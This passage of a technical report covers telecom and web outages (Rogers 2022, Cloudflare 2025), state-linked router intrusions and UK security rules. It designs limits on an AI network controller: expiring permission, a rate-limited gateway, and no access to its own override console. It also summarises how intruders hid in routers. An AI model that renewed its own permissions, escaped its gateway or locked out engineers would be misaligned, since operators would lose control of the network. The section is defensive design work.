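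The core had full redundancy, with equipment in different places and several paths across the country, according to *Witness Statement of Ron McKenzie* (2022), which McKenzie wrote after becoming Rogers' chief technology officer. Spare routers protect against the failure of individual routers, but here all the core routers received the same flood of routes and none limited how many it would accept. Xona concluded that such a limit could have prevented the failure.

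The risk rating was also wrong. Rogers used an algorithm that took past success into account, but five successful phases were poor evidence about a sixth that changed something different. The rating fell from "High" for the first change in the series to "Medium" and then "Low". Xona found that the low rating meant staff did not need laboratory tests or higher approvals. But Woodhead (2022), Rogers' chief regulatory officer, told the regulator in *Rogers Canada-wide service outage of July 2022* that testing and review had stayed at the highest level. Woodhead also confirmed that the approved procedure included deleting the filter. If this account is right, the reviewers saw the dangerous step and approved it.

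### How the engineers lost access

Rogers' management network ran over the core that it was supposed to help repair. Once the core failed, the problems followed from one another:

1. The engineer making the change lost the connection at 4:43 and could not finish the work or close the ticket.
2. Other remote staff could not reach the management network either. The network operations centre, from which Rogers monitors and controls its equipment, had no backup link from another provider.
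3. Without access to the failed routers, staff could not read their error logs.
4. Most staff used Rogers for their own phones and internet, so they had trouble contacting one another.
5. Engineers had to travel. Staff reached the operations centre 2 hours and 7 minutes after the change, and Rogers sent other operators' SIM cards to remote sites only after almost five hours.

Rogers had made several changes that night, and the incident team suspected two of them. The team first concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers and took about 14 hours to find. At around 6:00, Rogers' technology chief had called his counterparts at the competing operators Bell and Telus to warn them to watch for cyberattacks, which suggests that Rogers could not yet rule one out.

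The engineers then disconnected the distribution routers at fault and restarted the network in stages. They limited how quickly phones could register, because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again. Xona's timeline first lists restored service at 20:32, nearly 16 hours after the change, although Rogers said in its July filing that services started to return in the afternoon. Xona dates the end of the outage to 7:00 on 9 July, 26 hours after it began, but some customers had problems all weekend.

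The engineers therefore spent more than half of the outage finding a fault that had taken minutes to cause. Xona blames the lack of access for part of the delay. With a working management network, the engineers would have had the logs much earlier, though they would still have had to work out which change to reverse.

### Emergency calls and a radio network nobody could switch off

Rogers counted 10.242 million wireless and 2.92 million wireline customers affected by the outage, according to IT World Canada. The total of about 13.2 million may count people who had both services twice. The outage also disrupted the payment service Interac, which relied on Rogers for connectivity.

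Rogers' wireless customers completed about 60% as many emergency calls as on an average day. This does not mean that 60% of callers got through, because some people tried repeatedly and others gave up.

A phone that finds no signal from its own operator will normally use any available network for an emergency call. But Rogers' radio network was still transmitting after the core behind it had failed, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers and never tried another network. Rogers' engineers repeatedly considered switching the radio network off so that phones would connect to other networks. With the core down, they could not do this remotely and would have had to visit sites in person.

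The override failed because it depended on the part of the network that had broken. Even if it had worked, shutting down the radio network would have been a hard decision, because some emergency calls were still getting through on Rogers' older 2G and 3G networks, and the company estimated that turning the radio network back on would have taken several hours after the core had recovered.

Rogers could not move customers to Bell or Telus either, because it could not reach the subscriber databases it needed. It also doubted that any competitor could absorb more than 10 million extra users. Four public alerts in Saskatchewan, three of them tornado warnings, did not reach phones on Rogers' network. The company took almost four hours to notify the operators that run Canada's emergency call networks.

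### What an override needs when the network is down

The outage suggests five conditions that an override must meet to work during a failure. Xona's review directly supports three of them, and the other two are inferences.

| Condition | What happened at Rogers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent path to the equipment | The management network used the failed core, and the operations centre had no backup link | Xona found it missing |
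| Independent power | The published record mentions no power fault | Inference |
| Separate login and name services | Staff lost remote access, but the published record does not blame login or name servers | Inference |
| Contact between staff over another carrier | Staff had some SIM cards from other operators, but too few | Xona found it insufficient |
| Local access | Engineers could work on the equipment in person, but had to travel first | Xona found it too slow |

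An independent path has to reach the equipment itself. Routers usually have a console port, which accepts typed commands even when the router has stopped forwarding traffic. If a second provider's link ends at a management server and the connection from there to the routers still crosses the operator's core, an engineer can log in to the server during a core outage but cannot reach the routers.

A second link is useless if its modem loses power at the same time as the router. The Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Telecom Notice of Consultation CRTC 2025-226* (2025) cites a finding by the British regulator Ofcom that prolonged power cuts caused most mobile outages during major events in the UK.

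Operators can easily overlook that login may depend on the failed core. An engineer may reach a router over a working second link and enter the right password, but the router may have to check it with a central server on the far side of the core. Name servers, which translate machine names into numerical addresses, can cause the same trouble if they are behind the core. An operator can keep an emergency account on each router and a separate list of addresses. These accounts need careful protection because they bypass the usual central checks.

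Rogers did find one dependence of this kind outside its engineering staff. Some of its social media accounts required a second login step on a device connected to the Rogers network. In its July filing, attached to McKenzie's statement, the company said it planned to give its crisis staff another way to log in.

Rogers, Bell and Telus had agreed in 2015 to exchange SIM cards for emergencies, and the cards Rogers had already handed out helped its staff start coordinating. Rogers had held emergency drills, but these had not exposed the shortage of cards or the missing backup link. Xona recommended going beyond "tabletop" exercises, in which staff only talk through a scenario. For an override, a useful drill would block the normal management path and test whether an engineer can still stop a control loop.

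Local access eventually worked at Rogers because engineers only had to reach a limited number of important sites. Visiting sites would be a poor way to stop a control loop that runs separately in thousands of base stations.

### What Rogers changed and what it cost

Xona recommended that all operators physically and logically separate the management network from the data network, and give their operations centres backup links from other companies. Rogers had done both by the time of the review. Its new management network has its own core, distribution and access layers, and at some locations other providers' links connect directly to the equipment's consoles. Rogers also gave SIM cards from other operators to everyone on its incident and crisis teams.

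To prevent the original fault from recurring, Rogers limited how many routes could pass into OSPF and how many the OSPF database could hold. Its new risk algorithm would have rated the July change as high risk. Rogers also limited the number of changes in one night, which should make it easier to identify which change caused a fault.

Unlike the other remedies, automatic rollback needs no connection. The router starts a timer when an engineer enters a change, and restores the previous configuration if the engineer loses access before confirming it. Neither the core nor the distribution routers had this feature in 2022. Xona was unsure whether it would have helped on the distribution routers, where the mistake was. Rogers later introduced automated rollback on its core routers, but Xona's list of remedies describes rollback after a loss of access as still "under investigation".

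Rogers has not published what its separate management network cost. The best-known cost figure is for splitting the core into one for wireless and one for wireline services. Woodhead estimated in August 2022 that the split would cost 261 million Canadian dollars, excluding operating costs, and by October McKenzie put it at 286 million. The split is meant to stop one failure from taking down both services, but would not by itself give engineers access to a failed network. For comparison, Rogers credited customers with about 150 million dollars for the outage.

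Rogers told the CRTC in July 2025 that it had fully implemented Xona's recommendations, and repeated this in July 2026, according to *General Information*, a CRTC list of documents in the case. The core split has taken longer, and *Telecom*, a letter from CRTC staff (Baggley, 2025), noted that work on the core would continue in 2026.

### The case against full separation

Separate networks are expensive to build and run. Xona described splitting the core as a trade-off between cost, resilience and complexity, and noted that several large operators use a shared core. But it said that backup access for network management is mandatory. The distinction is reasonable because management traffic needs little bandwidth, so a second path for it can be much smaller than a second core.

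The regulator is considering compulsory resilience measures, which the industry opposes. The Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Reply CRTC 2025-226* (2026) argues that networks differ too much for uniform rules and that competition already gives operators strong reasons to invest. It cites the operator Eastlink, which warned that building a second road and pole line to some remote communities could make service there uneconomic.

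The point about remote communities is a good one, but it applies less to management access than to customers' traffic. A satellite link too slow for a town's internet service may be fast enough to send commands to a router, and Xona recommended satellite as an additional backup. The argument from competition is less convincing. Rogers faced the same commercial pressure before July 2022 and knew the consequences of failure from a serious wireless outage in April 2021, yet its management network still depended on its core.

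A second network also needs maintenance. Its software needs updates, its passwords and certificates expire, and a fault on a link that nobody uses may go unnoticed until an emergency. The two networks can fail together if engineers make the same bad change to both. Xona raised this problem about Rogers's split core, which protects against a shared outage only if Rogers avoids simultaneous upgrades that affect both cores in the same way.

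Separating the management network helps security in one way, because customers and their applications cannot normally reach a dedicated network. But an intruder could also use any console that engineers can reach through another provider, which is why British and American rules for management systems cover security as well as availability.

### If an automated controller had kept issuing changes

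Automation might have shortened the Rogers outage. A controller with its own path to the routers could have detected that the core began to fail two minutes after a change and restored the deleted filter. Rogers has since automated parts of its change process, and its investment plan after the outage included greater use of AI, according to MobileSyrup's *Rogers making progress on agreement for carriers to switch 911 calls* (2022). Xona supported the automation but advised Rogers to keep auditing the tools to prevent them from causing outages.

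The danger is that a controller may keep working when people cannot reach it. In 2022 the upgrade stopped when the engineer lost the connection, so the faulty configuration did not change while staff looked for it. They took 14 hours to find the cause, and were misled even with only two suspect changes to consider. A controller making one change every 15 minutes would have added 56 more in that time.

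A central controller behind the failed core would lose contact with the equipment too. It would be most dangerous during the recovery, when it might reconnect and send commands based on measurements from before the failure. A controller in each base station, however, could keep acting throughout the outage.

Suppose the base stations run the energy-saving function from the earlier examples. With the core down, phones carry almost no traffic, so the function measures a load close to zero and puts the booster cells to sleep. The measurements are accurate and the model is the approved one, but the decision is wrong because low traffic no longer means low demand. When the core returns, millions of phones try to reconnect through fewer cells. Engineers could not have sent a command to keep the boosters awake while they were locked out of the management network.

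An off switch that depends on sending a message cannot solve this. The operator can instead give the controller permission that expires after a set time, such as ten minutes, unless the control room renews it. If the renewals stop, the controller makes no more changes and wakes the cells. The timer has to run in the base station, where it works without the core, and the controller must not be able to renew its own permission.

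If a loop's permission to act expires without renewal, a broken link to the control room would stop healthy loops along with faulty ones. A loop without a simple safe state, such as one routing traffic around a broken cable, may need to keep its last working configuration when its permission expires.

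## British and American rules for separating the management system

Rogers' engineers lost control of their network because they could not reach its management system. Letting an intruder reach that system is at least as dangerous, and an intruder may find any path that operators build for their engineers. After a series of such intrusions, governments wrote detailed rules on who and what may connect to network equipment. None of the attacks described below is known to have involved an AI controller, but they matter for autonomous networks because a controller needs the access that the attackers wanted.

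### How the Salt Typhoon intruders used routers

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state. In CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies warned that hackers affiliated with China had broken into major telecom companies to spy on a large scale. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory signed by agencies from 13 countries, gave a fuller account. It draws on investigations up to July 2025, according to CISA (2025). The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon because the activity they investigated only partly overlaps with what security companies track under that name.

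The intruders had been active since at least 2021. They had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws in routers and firewalls, including one catalogued in 2018. Investigators had not seen them use a flaw unknown to the manufacturer. Even so, NSA and its partners describe how the intruders first got in as "a critical information gap".

More is known about what the intruders did once they controlled a router. They added their own addresses to its access list, which specifies the addresses allowed to connect to it, and opened remote-login services on unusual ports so that they could return.

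The intruders then tried to steal the engineers' passwords by using the router's recording function to capture its traffic with the central server that checks logins. In at least one case, the router stored the key protecting this traffic in an easily reversible form, so the intruders could have decrypted the passwords later. They also reconfigured some routers to send login attempts to a server they controlled.

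They also used any credentials they found for automation software. NSA gives the example of programs that log in to network devices to archive their configurations. Such a program needs access to a large part of the network, so its account is more useful to an intruder than one engineer's password. An AI controller's account would be more useful still, because it can change settings as well as read them. Misuse would also be harder to notice, since a controller makes changes at all hours.

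The intruders cleared logs and stopped routers from sending copies to central servers. Some of their techniques made their actions appear to come from an address inside the network, so an investigator can't rely on the source address in a log to show who gave a command.

### Valid commands that disabled thousands of modems

The Salt Typhoon intruders mainly wanted information. The attack on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat, shows that somebody with similar access can also disrupt a service. It took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Britain, the United States and the European Union later blamed Russia for the attack.

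According to Viasat's account of the incident, the attackers entered through a misconfigured virtual private network (VPN) appliance, a device that gives staff remote access, and reached the trusted management segment of the network. They then moved to the segment used to operate the network and sent management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory, and the modems could no longer connect. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. In Germany, the operator of about 5,800 wind turbines lost its remote connection to them.

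Viasat called the commands "legitimate" because they were ordinary management commands from the usual source, so the modems accepted them. Encryption and certificates would not have helped if the attackers were using a system that held valid credentials. The damage was also hard to undo remotely because the modems could not connect to receive a repair, and Viasat shipped tens of thousands of replacements.

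A base station is in the same position when an intruder sends it a sleep command through the management system.

### What is binding in Britain and what is advice

The UK's rules against such intrusions are more formal than those in the US. Parliament strengthened operators' security duties in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. The government then used its new powers to make regulations and issue a code of practice in 2022, according to the *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

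Version 1.1 of DSIT's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), issued on 14 July 2026, is now in force. It is the first update since the Code took effect, according to *Telecoms security and resilience*, an article by the industry association techUK. The changes respond to new threats and technologies and add detail where the industry asked for it, according to DSIT's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026).

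| Document | What it contains | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021 | General duties to keep networks secure | Binding |
| Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 | Specific duties, such as two-person approval of some changes | Binding, except on very small companies |
| Code of Practice, version 1.1 | Detailed technical measures with target dates | Guidance that the regulator and courts must take into account |
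| US and allied advisory, August 2025 | Signs of intrusion and recommended defences | Advice |

The Code is written for operators with relevant annual turnover of £50 million or more. An operator may meet its legal duties in another way, but it must explain why if the regulator, Ofcom, has reasonable grounds to suspect that it is not following the Code. Ofcom can fine operators for breaching the duties themselves. "Shall" therefore carries less force in the Code than in a law. DSIT uses the word where there is probably only one workable technical solution.

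Operators do not yet have to comply with much of the Code. They have until 31 March 2027 to implement most of the detailed measures on management access, and until 31 December 2028 to implement a new measure on automation.

### Separate workstations and separate segments

The Code calls the management system the "management plane". Engineers have often worked on it from the same computers they use for email. DSIT calls this a "browse-up" architecture and rules it out, because one malicious attachment could give an attacker an engineer's access to the network.

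Instead, engineers are to use a privileged access workstation, a locked-down computer kept for administration. It has no direct access to email or other office software and reaches only the internet services it needs to operate. It runs only authorised programs and attests to its software when it starts. For accounts that can change critical functions, engineers also need a second proof of identity, and the system that checks it must not depend on the operator's network. This rule would help both against a stolen password and in an outage like Rogers'.

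Under the Code, operators must also divide the management plane itself. Network devices must not be able to communicate with one another over it, so an intruder on one router cannot use it to attack the next. Operators must separate different suppliers' equipment, and must separate the access network from the core. A disruption in one segment must not affect the whole UK network. With these divisions, an attacker like the one in the KA-SAT case would have to break into several segments to reach every customer.

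The strictest rules cover what DSIT calls network oversight functions, the systems that control other critical functions. These systems need their own isolated management network, which engineers reach only from privileged workstations. Operators should assume that skilled attackers may already be inside, and rebuild the systems from known good software every 24 months. They must rebuild the workstations and intermediate servers used to manage these systems every year. An intruder who arrived just after a rebuild could remain in an oversight system for almost two years, so the operator also has to monitor changes in real time.

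### A month without outside support

Under regulation 3(3)(f), an operator must take appropriate and proportionate measures to be able to run its network, if necessary, without people, equipment or stored data outside the UK. Under the Code, if international connections fail, an operator should be able to keep data connections within the UK, mobile voice calls and text messages going for one month. It also needs to be able to move into the UK any functions the network requires.

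Regulation 7(5) also requires a written plan for keeping the network in normal operation if a supplier stops providing goods or services. Under the Code, operators that use managed services should keep enough expertise to bring the work back in-house or move it to another supplier.

These rules affect the design of an autonomous network, though DSIT does not spell out how. If the energy-saving model runs abroad, the operator needs either a copy that can run in the UK or a way to manage without it for a month. The operator could leave energy saving off for that long, but if it lost a traffic-routing loop, people would have to make the routing decisions every day. An operator that automates such work and then lets the engineers who understood it leave may be able to stay in its safe state for only a few days.

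### Default-deny lists, separate networks and logs

The American and allied advice is closer to instructions for configuring routers. The NSA and its partners recommend placing all device management services on a dedicated out-of-band network or in a management VRF, a separate routing table on shared equipment. Both keep customer traffic away from these services. But a VRF fails when the shared router fails, so it protects against intruders better than against an outage.

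Routers should control access to these services with a default-deny list, refusing every connection that the list does not expressly permit. An operator might permit two management servers and end the list with a line that refuses and records every other attempt. This is safer than blocking known bad addresses, because attackers can easily change theirs.

A default-deny list does not stop intruders who can edit it, as the Salt Typhoon intruders did. A separate network adds a second barrier, because adding an internet address to the list achieves little if the internet has no route to the management port. The agencies also advise operators to compare each router's running configuration with the approved version, which would reveal the added address.

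The agencies also recommend that management networks block all outgoing traffic except to approved systems, such as login servers and collectors of logs and telemetry. This makes it harder for intruders to copy data out or move from one router to another. Administrators should use only encrypted protocols and log in with cryptographic keys instead of passwords where practical. They should also replace default passwords, since the intruders routinely got into devices where both the username and the password were "cisco".

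Because the intruders deleted logs on the routers, NSA recommends sending logs over an encrypted link to a central server where nobody can alter them. Under the more exact British Code, operators should analyse logs within five minutes, keep those from critical equipment for 13 months and raise an alarm if any equipment stops sending them. The alarm is especially useful because an intruder who turns off logging draws attention to the router.

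The agencies also warn against responding too early. If an operator removes an intruder from one router while others remain compromised, the intruder may notice and hide, so the agencies prefer that operators establish the full extent of the intrusion and then remove everything at once. But if a controller is putting busy cells to sleep, the operator has to stop it first, even if that alerts the intruder.

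### How the British rules treat automation

The Code covers automation, though it has no separate chapter on AI. DSIT considers automation likely to be a network oversight function, because it normally controls other critical functions. An energy-saving controller for a whole city's cells would probably be classified this way, but one for a few rural cells might not.

Under the new automation measure, operators should use only data and software from trusted sources, validate them and check that the outputs are as expected. They should also consider how easily they could reverse a failed change or return to a manual process, and each automated process needs a named owner. This is closer to human override than anything in ETSI's security requirements for closed loops. However, operators only have to consider how easily they could go back, so an operator that concluded it would be difficult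 would still satisfy this part of the measure.

The binding regulations both promote and limit automation. Regulation 8(2)(g) requires operators to change critical functions through automation where possible. Under regulation 8(2)(c), one authorised person must propose any "significant or manual" change to a critical function and another must approve it beforehand. Putting one booster cell to sleep is unlikely to count as significant. Shutting down all the boosters in a city might, in which case a closed loop could not lawfully do it alone. An operator should decide which changes count as significant before it switches the controller on.

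Turning a controller off by hand could also count as a manual change to a critical function. As worded, regulation 8(2)(c) has no exception for emergencies, although the Code allows operators to suspend security requirements temporarily if they record and audit the suspension. An operator would be wise to approve the emergency stop in advance, so that one engineer can use it alone at any hour. Restarting the controller is less urgent and could require two people.

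### Drawing the boundary around an AI controller

A controller cannot be cut off completely, because it has to receive telemetry and send commands. But it doesn't need a login on any base station. The following design for the energy-saving controller applies the British and allied rules and adds some measures that neither contains.

A collector inside the management system gathers load measurements and copies them to a separate store. The controller reads the copies and has no connection to the equipment that produced the measurements. DSIT recommends this arrangement for people who only need to look at network data. Giving them a read-only login is riskier, because equipment tends to trust its management interface and a user with read-only access may be able to gain more access fairly easily. The link between the collector and the store should allow no traffic back to the collector.

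The controller sends its requests to a gateway, a small server that accepts only a few kinds of message, such as "put cell 4172 to sleep" and "wake cell 4172". The gateway checks that the cell is on an approved list, then passes the command to the management system using the gateway's own credentials, which the controller never sees. An intruder who took over the controller could misuse those few messages but could not open a remote login, edit an access list or overwrite a base station's memory.

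The gateway can also limit the rate of commands. If a region has 2,000 booster cells and the gateway accepts 20 sleep commands a minute, an intruder would need 100 minutes to put every cell to sleep. If the operator analyses its logs within five minutes, as the Code specifies, no more than 100 cells, or 5%, would be asleep when the first warning appeared, whereas all 2,000 could be asleep by then without the limit.

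The limit wastes some energy. If all 2,000 cells were ready to sleep at midnight, they would wait 50 minutes on average, which is about 14% of a six-hour night. In practice cells empty at different times, so the loss would be smaller. Wake commands should have no such limit in this example, because delaying them harms customers.

A single controller for the whole country could undo the separation between segments. If it can send commands to every supplier's equipment, so can an intruder in the controller. Each segment therefore needs its own gateway, with its own credentials and limit.

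Neither the controller nor the gateway should connect directly to the internet. AI software often downloads models and code libraries as it runs. The operator can instead keep approved copies on an internal server and bring in new ones through a controlled import that checks signatures before anything reaches the controller.

Training systems are easier to attack because developers need to experiment, install new libraries and bring in outside data. A training system should receive copies of telemetry and return signed model files, but have no route to the gateway. A 2021 breach at the American operator T-Mobile, which did not involve AI, shows the danger of connecting test and live systems. According to DSIT, evidence indicates that the attacker reached test equipment exposed to the internet, moved from there into the operational network and guessed passwords on its servers. The breach exposed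 the personal data of nearly 50 million customers.

The console for stopping the controller belongs on a privileged workstation in the management system. It needs one connection to the gateway, so that engineers can block all further requests from the controller, and another route to the base stations, so that they can wake the cells. The controller must have no account on the console and no permission to change the gateway, the access lists or the engineers' logins. Otherwise an error or an intruder in the controller could lock out the engineers trying to stop the controller. The Code provides for emergency "break-glass" accounts, with different credentials for each piece of equipment and an alert whenever somebody uses one.

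This boundary limits what a compromised controller can do, but the gateway still accepts bad decisions within those limits. Catching them requires checking individual commands.

### Models hosted in the cloud

Hosting a model in the cloud puts part of the control loop on servers that another company owns and administers. Operators have good reasons to want this. If retraining takes 20 hours a week, specialised hardware bought for retraining would stand idle 88% of the time. The largest models may be available only as a cloud service. A big cloud company may also secure and update its servers better than a medium-sized operator could, and its servers can stay up when the operator's core network is down.

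DSIT permits cloud hosting but leaves the operator responsible for security. The Code treats the cloud company as a third-party administrator, meaning an outside firm with privileged access. It warns that an attacker who compromises such a firm may reach several networks at once, and cites a Chinese espionage campaign, made public in 2018, in which attackers broke into managed service providers and used their trusted connections to reach customers. DSIT also concedes that three of its separation measures may need an alternative approach in a cloud. One is a separate administrative domain for each operator, which is hard to arrange when the same engineers run the servers for everyone.

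Training is the easier part to move to the cloud. The operator removes anything about individual customers from the telemetry and sends it to the cloud company, which returns a signed model file for testing. The cloud company never needs a live connection to the network. It could still poison the model, or be tricked into doing so, but the operator would have a chance to find out before using it.

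Live control from the cloud is much riskier because commands arrive continuously from outside. An operator that needs it should keep the gateway and the override console on its own premises and treat the cloud model's messages as requests from an untrusted source. If the connection fails, the gateway can wake any sleeping cells after a set time. The Code also recommends that oversight functions normally run in the UK with UK-based staff, as far as reasonably practicable. This rules out some cloud services or makes them hard to justify.

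For energy saving, it is usually better to train the model in the cloud and run it locally. A model that forecasts the load on a few thousand cells can run on an ordinary server. The case for live cloud control is stronger for large AI agents that diagnose unfamiliar faults, but these agents also need wider access to the network, so a mistake or an intrusion could do more damage.

### Remote support from suppliers

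Suppliers often know their equipment and models better than the operator does. An operator with a dozen suppliers can't keep a specialist for every product on duty overnight, and remote support can resolve in an hour a fault that would otherwise wait two days for an engineer. The Code recognises direct troubleshooting by suppliers as part of a normal support contract.

But a permanent supplier connection bypasses much of the separation described above. The Salt Typhoon intruders used trusted connections between companies to move from one network to another. DSIT therefore does not allow outside administrators routine, direct access to network equipment. They have to connect through a server the operator owns and controls, for a purpose recorded in a ticket, and the operator logs everything they do. The regulations also forbid anyone to use such access from listed countries, even through an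 automated process.

If the energy-saving model starts putting the wrong cells to sleep, the control room stops the loop, wakes the cells and opens a two-hour session for the supplier. The supplier's engineer can see the telemetry copies, the model's logs and its recent requests, but cannot reach the gateway. If the engineer finds the fault, the supplier sends the corrected model as a signed file, and the operator tests it before use.

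This may take until the following afternoon, whereas a supplier with permanent access could have replaced the model within minutes. The operators have a much stronger case for faster access where a loop has no simple safe state, because the delay could prolong an outage. Keeping a tested earlier version on site would partly meet that need without a permanent connection.

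## The Cloudflare outages of 2025: a faulty model input file and a failing off switch

Signatures and separate management networks do not stop an operator from sending a faulty file to its own equipment. Cloudflare did this on 18 November 2025 and lost most of its core traffic for about three hours. On 5 December an off switch caused a second, shorter outage.

Cloudflare runs a global network of servers that stand between websites and their visitors, deliver pages faster and filter out attacks. It estimates that roughly 20% of websites use its services, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025). The first outage began with an input file for a machine-learning model and the second with a switch for disabling faulty rules. An autonomous telecom network needs both such files and such switches, so the outages are relevant here even though Cloudflare is not a telephone carrier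 and no AI acted on its own in either case.

### How a permission change broke the bot detector

Cloudflare's bot-detection model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person, and websites can block requests according to the score. Every five minutes, Cloudflare generated a new file listing the features, or request traits, that the model uses and sent it to its whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

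In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive traced the fault to a change in database permissions (Prince, 2025). The database stores its data in tables on many machines, and users normally query a combined table that draws on them. The program that made the feature file got its list of features by querying a table's column names. The query specified the table but not its database, which worked as long as the program's account could see only the combined table.

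At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving accounts explicit access to the underlying tables so they could limit each user's queries separately. The query then also returned the columns of those tables, which filled the feature file with duplicates.

To save time, the bot-detection software reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features. It normally used about 60, but the bad file had more than 200. (Prince describes the file as having doubled in size. Twice 60 is only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled if the other figures are right.)

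Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request. The new proxy checked the file against the limit, but its programmers had used a command that crashes the program if the check returns an error, so visitors to the affected websites got an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors.

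The feature file had full input integrity, so a signature would not have prevented the outage. Cloudflare trusted the file because its own systems had generated it.

### Three hours of errors and a suspected attack

The permission change reached the database one part at a time, so each new feature file was good or bad depending on which part ran the query. The whole network failed and recovered as good and bad files alternated. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's internet-monitoring service, describes how the same test of the same website could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Eventually every part of the database produced bad files and the errors became constant.

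| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Staff move two affected services to the old proxy, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the generation of new files and finish testing an old one |
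| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Faults inside a network do not usually come and go like this, and there had recently been a series of very large attacks, so the engineers suspected another one. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time, and some staff thought that an attacker was targeting both the page and the network. Staff also spent time trying to repair a data-storage service whose errors had been the first symptom.

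Prince called the outage the company's worst since 2019. ThousandEyes lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. Prince dates the start to 11:20, which is 3 hours and 10 minutes before most traffic recovered. A later Cloudflare post gives the duration as about 2 hours and 10 minutes, but the timeline supports the longer figure.

Finding the cause took just over two hours, and another 47 minutes passed before staff stopped the bad files. They had to halt the program that made the files, put an old file into the distribution queue by hand and restart the proxy. A prepared and practised rollback would have saved much of those 47 minutes, but none of the time spent on diagnosis.

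### An off switch that stopped traffic

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall holds part of each request in memory to inspect it, and engineers were gradually raising the size limit for that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off.

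They did so with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. For such a rule, the old proxy first ran the second set, then attached the results to a record of the first rule. The kill switch correctly stopped the second set from running, so the record did not exist. The proxy still went on to attach the results, which caused an error, and the visitor got an error page.

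The programming mistake had been in the code for years. The switch worked through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds, so the change made at 08:47 had taken full effect by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50. Staff reversed the change at 09:11 and service returned a minute later, about 25 minutes after the outage began. The outage affected customers who were still on the old proxy and used a particular set of firewall rules, and who together accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

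The December error did not affect the new proxy, which is written in a language that prevents this kind of mistake. In November, however, the new proxy crashed while the old one kept running. Replacing the old proxy would therefore have prevented the December outage but made the November one worse.

### Checking data that an operator makes itself

After the November outage, Cloudflare's first promise was to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users. An operator needs such checks for every file that feeds a model, because a fault in the operator's own database can do as much damage as an attacker's false measurements.

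About 60 features were normally in use, so a rule that held back any file whose feature count had changed by more than 20% would have accepted between 48 and 72 features and rejected the bad file. A check for duplicate names would also have rejected it. A rule like this will sometimes hold back a good file because engineers have added many features at once, but that does little harm if the previous file stays in use and somebody gets an alert.

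The checks are best done twice, once before the file goes out and once on each server that loads it. The people who write the program that generates the file are likely to repeat their wrong assumptions in that program's checks. The receiving server is also the only place where an operator can be sure that the file fits into the available memory. Cloudflare did have a check there, but the server had no sensible way to respond when the check failed.

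For the energy-saving function in the earlier examples, the equivalent file might list the load on each of 2,000 cells. The function should confirm that every cell in the inventory appears exactly once and that every load is between 0 and 100%. It could then run on the new file without sending commands and compare its output with the previous output. If it would put four times as many cells to sleep as before, an engineer should check the file before the function sends any commands, even if every row is valid.

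### Sending files out in stages

Cloudflare already had a careful process for releasing software. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, calls it health-mediated deployment. A new version goes first to the company's employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. At each stage the system compares measures such as the error rate with limits the responsible team has set, and it can restore the old version automatically.

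Configuration changes skipped all of this, according to Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025). The distinction between software and configuration is convenient for engineers but a poor guide to risk, because changing a setting can stop a server as completely as changing a program.

Cloudflare skipped the stages for speed, which is a fair reason in bot detection, but some staging is possible even for a file that changes every five minutes. An operator could send each file to 1% of its servers, then to 10%, 50% and all of them, at five-minute intervals. The last servers would receive each file 15 minutes late, and up to four versions would be in use at once. In November, the first bad file would have crashed 1% of the servers. The system would then have had to stop releasing files, because the same query could have produced another bad one five minutes later.

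A staged rollout only catches faults that affect the metrics being monitored. On the old proxy, the bad file produced scores of zero but no error pages, so a check based on the error rate would have passed it at every stage. Checks on a model also need to measure its outputs, such as the share of requests it classifies as bots or the share of cells it puts to sleep.

The waiting time also has to suit the task. A file that puts too many cells to sleep at three in the morning may do no visible harm until eight. An operator would have to try it in one district through a morning rush before using it everywhere.

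### Failing open, failing closed and failing stale

When a security check breaks, a system that fails open lets traffic through unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks it. In November the new proxy failed closed, although nobody had chosen that behavior for bot detection. Cloudflare later identified two points where better handling would probably have spared its customers. The software that read the bad file could have fallen back on tested default values. When the bot detector failed, the proxy could have assigned requests an acceptable score and let them through.

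The default score needs some thought, even though zero may look neutral to a programmer. Websites that blocked bots treated the old proxy's score of zero as a sign of a bot, so for them the old proxy failed closed too.

Failing closed also left some websites less protected. Some customers changed their address records so that visitors bypassed Cloudflare, which meant losing its firewall as well as its bot detection. ThousandEyes saw the first of these changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several well-known sites had bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours, and that attackers could have noticed the change in the public records. If the bot detector had failed open, those sites would have lost only bot detection.

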